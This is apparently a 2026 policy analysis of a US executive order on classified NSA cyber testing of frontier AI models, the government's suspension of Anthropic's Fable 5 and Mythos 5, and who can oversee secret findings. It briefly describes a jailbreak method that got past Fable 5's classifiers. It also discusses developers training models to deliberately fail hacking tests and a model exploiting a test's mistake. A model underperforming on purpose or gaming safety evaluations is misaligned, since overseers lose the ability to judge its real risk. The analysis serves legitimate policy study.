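By its own terms, the order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the system is only half voluntary, because developers can decline the program but not the label.

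The benchmark covers cyber capability only. A model that could design a new pathogen would not be covered if it were bad at hacking, and the order gives the government no new say over the thresholds for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Being labeled a covered model also has weaker consequences than crossing a company's own threshold, because the order only invites the developer to a government preview and requires no safeguards.

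The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the system could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Thirty days is short for expert red-teaming, given that the NNSA's pilot with Claude took about ten months.

### What the NSA knows about hacking

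The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks and helps protect American military ones, so it presumably knows of unpublished software flaws and which steps of a break-in defenders usually catch. It should also have a good idea of what foreign hackers can already do without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. The agency's AI security center advertises a "hacker mindset" and "extensive threat insights" on the NSA website.

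But the government doesn't monopolize knowledge of cyber hazards the way it does knowledge of nuclear weapons. An AI company can test a software attack on its own computers, whereas it can't find out whether a bomb designed by its model would work. Private security firms also investigate cyber intrusions every day and publish much of what they learn. In April 2026, Anthropic recognized the danger of its Mythos Preview model without a classified threshold and withheld it from the public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old, according to The Next Web (2026).

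The NSA also needs the developers' knowledge of their models. About six Anthropic engineers were at the agency in June helping it use Mythos for intelligence work, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), citing the Financial Times.

The government knows how well its own secret networks would stand up to a model, which no company could learn alone. Mythos had found vulnerabilities in such systems within hours. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Officials later clarified that the model had found flaws quickly rather than exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. The difference matters because an attacker who has found a flaw must still reach the system,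 write code that exploits the flaw and avoid detection, and any of those steps could be the bottleneck.

Knowledge of cyber hazards is knowledge of flaws in the target, and it goes out of date as soon as someone fixes them. A nuclear threshold could stay in place for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. A sensible cyber threshold would have to rise as defenses improve, and only someone who knows how good the defenses are can say by how much.

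The NSA is also a customer. It has been using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to a New York Times report summarized in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Because the NSA attacks networks, it benefits from having a powerful model before its targets have used the same model to fix their software. It therefore has a motive to favor long previews regardless of any danger to the public, and its record in cryptography is a reason to take this conflict of interest seriously.

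### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the classified benchmark was due, his administration forced two models off the market.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defense. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known about the planned release and had not objected.

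Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

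On the morning of June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

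Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the method to be essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had also seen a report that it believed was behind the directive, and said that other public models could do the same work.

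The government's account focuses on Anthropic's response. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Officials also maintained that the bypass gave users dangerous hacking abilities, but they did not publish the letter or their evidence.

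The directive's legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Lutnick most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but the concern here was hacking. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never one that covered every foreigner. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".

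### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the interim, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the department that imposed the controls had experts who considered Fable 5 well protected.

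Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, have its own staff work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for government research. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including detecting and addressing security risks proactively, the German broadcaster DW reported. These promises go well beyond the order, which does not mention access to safeguards.

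### How far classified expertise drove the decision

Very little of what is publicly known about the directive matches the procedure in the order.

| Power | The order | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | The NSA's director | The classified threshold was not due until August. |
| Designing the test | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Amazon's researchers |
| Judging the result | The NSA's director | Administration officials, on evidence they did not publish |
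| Acting on it | The developer | The Commerce Department |

There are some signs that secret knowledge played a part. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The agency knew how quickly Mythos had found flaws in secret networks. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If those networks were full of flaws that Mythos could find, a short delay was a reasonable precaution, and officials could not have explained it publicly without alerting foreign intelligence services to the flaws.

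But the NSA's concern may have been mainly about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organizations that would get the model, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access, but the episode damaged trust. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the directive to this concern. If these reports are right, the government's most important secret was threat intelligence about a customer, which testing the model's abilities would not have revealed. The Post's account relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper, so there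 is reason for some caution about its account of Amazon's warning as only the final prompt for the directive.

The evidence that set off the directive came from a private company, Amazon, and required no clearance. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Amazon's report also included code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write that code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. She said the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

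These tests come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. They show that the examples in the report were harmless, but officials may have worried that the same method would reach more dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks it would not have. The company had set the classifiers to block many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and it believes the Amazon technique got only requests of that kind past them. Outsiders can't check this without access to the classifiers.

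The classified threshold would not have settled the argument even if it had been ready, because it measures hacking ability, and both sides already agreed that the model underlying Fable 5 was very good at hacking. They disagreed about whether the safeguards were strong enough, and the order has no standard for that. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft standard would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

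Classified knowledge probably made officials more nervous about Mythos, and so quicker to act on a report that might otherwise have led to a routine fix. No public evidence suggests that a classified test of Fable 5 determined their response.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

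OpenAI released the model to trusted partners first and everyone else later, following the order's pattern, but the framework was still five weeks from completion. The administration gave no public reason for the request, and it is not known whether the NSA had tested the model.

The delay lasted only twelve days, but the case is arguably better evidence of a new government power than the Fable 5 directive. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials were not reacting to a jailbreak of a public product. OpenAI agreed to their request two weeks after Anthropic had turned down a similar one and lost its best product for most of a month. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. This in effect defined the threshold by comparison with a rival's product, so OpenAI could understand it without seeing a classified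 benchmark.

### The framework that nobody published

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but did not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House shares the details only with companies that take part.

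Even those companies may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the White House presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely relying on memory. That version had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. In June, Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House, in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

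Under the framework, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, which added that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. If the term means the three most capable models available, Mythos 5 might have been covered in June but not by the end of the year, although it would be just as good at breaking into a hospital that had not updated its software. If it means a fixed level of ability, almost every new model will be covered before long, and the NSA will have to test them all.

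The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Developers can't recall these models once they are released, so a check before release is more useful for them than for any others. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying that a voluntary arrangement "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. He is probably right, since a Chinese company has little reason to send its models to the NSA. But American companies also release open-weight models, and the framework excludes those too.

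"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27. He did not name any companies, and his remarks did not establish that any developer had yet submitted a model under the framework. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks. In September the agency was still helping to implement the order, according to Defense One (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The names of any models the NSA has designated as covered do not appear to be public.

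### Necessary secrecy or hidden licensing

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Publishing the test tasks would show hackers which attacks the NSA considers difficult and dangerous, and might reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could also train a model to do badly on those tasks, or stop just short of a published threshold. The results can be sensitive too, because a report that a model found flaws in a certain kind of network shows attackers where to look.

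None of this applies to the framework, because its rules on who counts as a trusted partner, how long a review may last and how a company can object contain no information about hacking. The White House kept these rules private even though it evidently agreed that they were not sensitive enough to classify.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. A developer that takes part in the process can ask whether a model still in training is covered, then ask again about a stronger version. After a few answers it would know roughly where the threshold lies, while a smaller company outside the process would learn nothing. Early access to a powerful model is also valuable in itself, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

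The opposing view is that the United States now has a licensing system without public rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president in effect decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the government secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was legitimate.

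Transformer similarly argues that the June directive was arbitrary, because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold and acted after customers had begun to rely on the model. It accepts, however, that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

The order's text forbids mandatory licensing, and no company has to join the framework, but a source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces". In June 2026, another source called the export control letter to Anthropic "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would risk a fight with the White House. In June and early July, two of the leading developers could not sell their newest models freely without the administration's consent, which is licensing in practice.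 Both cases date from before the framework was finished, so they are weaker evidence of how the government has used its influence since.

The two views are compatible, because the NSA could keep its test questions secret while the White House published the procedure, the consequences of being covered and a way to appeal. The June directive suggests why publishing these would be worthwhile. It moved control over a release from a developer to the government, which the NNSA's expertise in nuclear weapons never did. But the power to do so came from export law, and the government could have used it just as effectively without any expertise.

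### What the bills would change

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A civilian department would then openly hold the power to stop a release, under a law written for AI.

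The bills differ in how much of the companies' role the government would take over. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would presumably keep writing most of their own thresholds, though a regulator could overrule the outcome. Trahan told Fortune that AI governance belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the government and the developer disagreed about a test result, the model would stay off the market until the government was satisfied, the reverse of what happens under the companies' frameworks.

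The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several generations of models to appear at the 2026 pace of development.

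A civilian regulator would still need a source of hazard knowledge. The NSA would probably go on running the classified cyber tests, and the regulator would receive a summary, much as Anthropic did from the NNSA. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would address this more directly by having NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months. They would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories already use.

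Under that plan, people with access to the secrets would write the thresholds for weapons as well as for hacking. Publishing the levels would limit how specific they could be. A public document could include "saves a state weapons program more than a year" but not the list of steps that take a year. A developer would therefore still need a government tester to find out which level its model had reached.

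## Who can check a classified finding

Suppose the NSA gives a new model 100 secret hacking tasks, with a threshold of 60. The model solves 63, and the agency's director designates it a covered frontier model. These numbers are invented, and the real benchmark may work differently. If the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% range for the model's true success rate is about 53% to 72%, so the finding could easily be wrong. A model with a true rate of 58% would score 60 or more about 38% of the time. Someone who hears only that the model "crosses the threshold" cannot know whether it solved 63 tasks or 98, or whether the tasks were any good.

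| Reviewer | What they could see | What they could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared staff | Whatever the NSA's director shares | How the agency ran the test |
| Developer's other staff | Probably only the outcome | Little, except by citing their own tests |
| Other agencies | The tests, if they helped design them | Everything, but only as advice |
| Inspectors general | The agency's records | Whether officials followed the rules |
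| Congressional committees | Secret briefings and documents | Everything, through hearings, budgets and laws |
| Courts | Secret evidence, read by the judge alone | Whether the government acted lawfully |
| Outside scientists | The model, once it is on sale | The result, by running their own tests |
| Allied governments | What Washington shares | The result, if they can test the model too |
| The public | Perhaps only a delayed release | Nothing directly |

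### Inside the classified system

The NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with the developer. A cleared engineer at the company might notice that the agency had counted a task as solved when the model had only exploited a mistake in the test. But the engineer could not ask an uncleared colleague who trained the model why it did that. Merve Hickok, who heads an AI policy nonprofit, warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that developers without clearances may not learn their own models' scores.

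Developers also have reason to look only for mistakes that overstate a model's danger. A company will search hard for flaws in a test that puts its model over the threshold. If the NSA finds that the model is below the threshold, the company will probably release it, even if its engineers suspect that the testers missed something.

The Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark, so their experts could object to a bad task or threshold, but the NSA's director can overrule them. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes this arrangement because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

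CAISI could run its own unclassified tests on the model and reach a different answer, but its independence is in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a November story carried by ABC News, that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center also has no permanent director. The administration fired one director in April within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

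The NSA has its own inspector general, whose staff can read classified records and question employees. They could discover that the director had skipped a required consultation, or had designated a model that scored 59 when the threshold was 60. They would need outside experts to judge whether 60 was sensible. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests, though he must report this to Congress. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

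### What Congress can do

In principle, members of Congress are the strongest reviewers of a classified finding. They don't need clearances, and the intelligence committees have cleared staff. They could ask for the score, the tasks and other agencies' objections, and could cut the program's budget if they disliked the answers.

Members of Congress can't review a finding unless they know it exists. Hickok points out that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Members who learn something in a secret briefing also can't easily use it in public, so a senator who thought the threshold was far too high could say so but not explain why.

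The power to compel testimony generally belongs to the majority party. In August 2026, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked the White House science adviser for a briefing on an unrelated research program, but acknowledged that they could not force him to testify while in the minority.

### How courts treat secret evidence

A developer that challenged only the label would probably lose in court before a judge looked at any evidence, because the label alone has no legal effect. The developer would have a better case if the government blocked a release, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

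The leading precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects on national security grounds without showing it any evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that he had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The court held that the government must first notify the company of the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but does not have to disclose the classified evidence.

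Under that rule, a developer with a blocked model would learn of the decision and see the unclassified file, but the score of 63 and the tasks would stay secret. If the government's reasons were almost entirely classified, the file might be nearly empty. It might also be hard to show that limiting who can use a model takes the developer's property in the way a forced sale does.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Justice Department defended the law in court partly with classified filings, which TikTok's lawyers could not read. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024 and the Supreme Court did so in January 2025, both relying only on the public record. The Supreme Court therefore didn't decide whether a company can lose a case because of evidence it has never seen. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed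 the decision not to rely on the classified filings, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

Companies challenge government findings more successfully when they can read the reasons for them. In 2021 the Defense Department labeled the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company. Its reasons included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A federal judge found these reasons unconvincing and suspended the label, and the department soon withdrew it. If the reasons had been classified, Xiaomi could not have shown that they were weak.

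Decisions under the export control law that the Commerce Department most likely used against Anthropic are harder to challenge, because the law exempts them from the ordinary process for judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. In any lawsuit, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of the case and sometimes ends it.

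The public also had no legal right to comment on the threshold before the NSA set it. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The government could also argue that a voluntary framework isn't a rule. The exemption doesn't require secrecy, so the White House could still have asked for comments on the unclassified parts, much as NIST is doing with its draft on uplift studies.

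### Asking for the records

Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. At least four of the act's nine exemptions could apply here. They cover properly classified information, confidential business information, many internal deliberations, and anything that another law protects. One such law, from 1959, lets the NSA withhold information about its own activities. A judge may inspect the documents in private but usually defers to the agency on the harm that release would cause.

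Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the act to request the White House's AI testing framework and then sued several agencies, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Less than two weeks later, the group had 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who received a copy from the group, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework had been revealed "very partly".

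The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. If the framework is unclassified, as Constantin reported, the government needs an exemption other than classification to withhold it. The lawsuit has still achieved more than the letters from Congress, because it has produced some documents.

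### Scientists, allies and the public

Outside scientists can test a model themselves once it is on sale, but usually only with its safeguards on. Developers often give government testers a version without them. If the scientists found less hacking ability in a model than the NSA did, they wouldn't know whether the agency was wrong or the safeguards were working. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, there is no agreement on how much access independent evaluators need.

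RUSI also objects that the executive order lets the US government see new models before any other country does, on criteria that no outsider can see. It contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts under a published law. Developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Britain is probably in the best position to check an American finding, since UK AISI tests many of the same models. But its results would only show whether the two governments agreed, and both might be using the same flawed method.

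The public has the least information with which to check a classified finding. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, said that people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". When a company delays a release, people may guess that there was a finding, but companies delay releases for many other reasons.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

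Until June 2026, CAISI was the part of this system that sometimes published its results. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

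CAISI had never published much. By May 5 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only five public write-ups on particular models can be found from before the halt. Four are on NIST's list of the center's updates, and the fifth is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The public had therefore seen at most about one evaluation in eight, though this is a rough comparison because NIST has not explained how it counts evaluations. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

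In late 2024 the center published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run jointly with its British counterpart. Its three later write-ups were all about Chinese models. One of them, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. When officials told the center to stop, it had therefore not published a full evaluation of a new American model for about a year and a half. In May the Commerce Department also removed details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

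Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In a letter dated June 26, Budd (2026) wrote that publishing findings helps American researchers and alerts companies to unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should have a role, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". His office released the letter on June 30 with the statement *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, one of whom had reportedly helped give the instruction.

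CAISI has published one evaluation since then, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. It appeared on July 23, a few days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights. On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

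The center had not resumed regular publication by November 8, when the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The White House had finished the testing framework three months earlier, so implementing the order no longer explains the pause very well. The center still publishes on methods, including the November draft on uplift studies, and Scale AI released the scores from the chemistry benchmark it built with the center. But the government keeps its own judgments of American models private.

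### What needs to be secret

The 100 tasks in the example need to stay secret, and so does intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. Methods that show which attacks the government can detect also need to stay secret, as Hickok accepts.

The government seems to have much less reason to hide the type of threshold, the name of the official who decides, the error rate, the deadlines or the right of appeal. For example, the NSA could disclose that, about 38% of the time, its test wrongly designates a model whose true success rate is 58%. Disclosing this wouldn't help a hacker, but it might lead a senator to ask why the agency didn't use more tasks.

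De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, proposes detailed public rules in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She notes that it is unclear when the order's 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She would let the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. If the developer disagreed, it would receive the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority.

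These rules would help most with mistakes that hurt developers. A company won't appeal a finding that its dangerous model is safe. Automatic release at the deadline would make that mistake more likely if the testers were short of time.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much a government can publish about hacking. The testers used a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

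The assessment also describes the test's weaknesses. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An outside scientist can repeat the browser test or argue that the network test was too easy, but could do neither if the only published result were that Kimi K3 fell below a secret threshold.

### Whether a published threshold helps attackers

A public threshold would give attackers some information. If the NSA announced that the threshold covers any model able to take over a corporate network unaided, criminals would learn that a model without the label probably can't do that, and might save time by ignoring that model. But they can already find this out by trying the model or reading the Kimi K3 assessment.

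The wording of a threshold matters more, because one that mentioned a particular kind of target, such as the control systems of water plants, would suggest where officials expect defenses to fail. A general description of skill would reveal much less. If the NSA could not define a sensible threshold without naming the target, it would have a good reason to keep that part of the threshold secret.

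A stronger objection is that companies would aim just below a published threshold. For example, in 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain published limits, and Nvidia soon sold slightly slower versions that stayed within them. The government tightened the rules a year later. De Mooy still considers export controls a good model, because companies could work out their obligations from public numbers while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

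Aiming below the threshold is less of a problem for AI models as long as the tasks stay secret. A developer that makes its model worse at hacking to avoid the label also makes it less dangerous. The developer could cheat by training the model to fail anything that looks like a hacking test, but it can already do that because it knows from the executive order that the benchmark measures cyber capability.

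### Government research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting an independent assessor between the developer and the NSA. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

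A center like this could catch a badly run test, or give the model in the example another 100 tasks. If the model solved 63 of those too, the 95% range would narrow only to about 56% to 69%, which still includes 60%. The center could at least report that the result was inconclusive.

The assessors would be independent of AI companies but not of the government. They would be chosen by the department that includes the NSA, and they already work for the agencies whose results they would check, so an assessor that often found fault might worry about losing its next contract. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The public would learn at most that another secret assessment had reached the same answer, and nobody outside the government would have reviewed whether the threshold was set correctly.

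In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the federation also proposed a research center for the Commerce Department that could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. If the center were the assessor, the Defense Department would not be sponsoring a check on its own agency, the NSA. But the center would still need the NSA's secrets to check a classified finding, and its sponsor would be the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic.

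### Public criteria with secret tests

Another option is to publish the criteria and keep the tests secret. De Mooy suggests a public screen that tells developers in advance whether to expect a review, followed by classified testing. The screen could be based on the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act sets its line at 10^25 operations, and some American proposals have used 10^26. She acknowledges that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep getting more ability from less of it, and training added at the end can change what a model can do.

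If the government published its criteria, outsiders could debate whether it was worried about the right abilities, but they couldn't check that the secret test measured them. For example, the NSA might publish a criterion about breaking into well-defended networks and then test models on a network with no defenders, like the one in the Kimi K3 assessment. NIST disclosed that weakness in the Kimi K3 assessment, but the public would never hear of it in a classified test.

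### Unclassified summaries

De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and to announce promptly when it restricts a model. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Even simple figures could reveal a pattern, such as one company's reviews always taking 30 days and a rival's taking five.

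The UK AI Security Institute already publishes something more informative, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of its tests in areas that include national security. Such a summary shows how quickly AI abilities are growing, which helps the people who have to prepare for them.

Readers can't check an individual finding from a summary, and the agency chooses what the summary includes. When CAISI's latest evaluation left out censorship, Khanna noticed because earlier evaluations had covered it. He could not have noticed a missing subject that CAISI had never published on.

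### Standing scientific advisers

A group of outside scientists with security clearances could review the benchmark itself. The best-known example of such a group is JASON, made up mostly of academic scientists, which has advised the US government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed secret research by the nuclear weapons laboratories into how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. JASON concluded that most types would last at least a century, well beyond earlier official estimates, and this conclusion was published in an unclassified summary. Congress could use it to decide whether the country needed a large new factory for making cores, and nobody had to publish how the cores are made.

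A panel like JASON could read all 100 tasks, ask why the threshold was 60 and publish a general answer. It would not have time to check each model, because JASON's studies usually take months and a review under the executive order lasts at most 30 days. It would also depend on the agencies it advised, as JASON does. Agencies choose most of JASON's questions and can keep its reports classified, and in 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with the group. Congress could give an AI panel its own budget and the right to choose its subjects.

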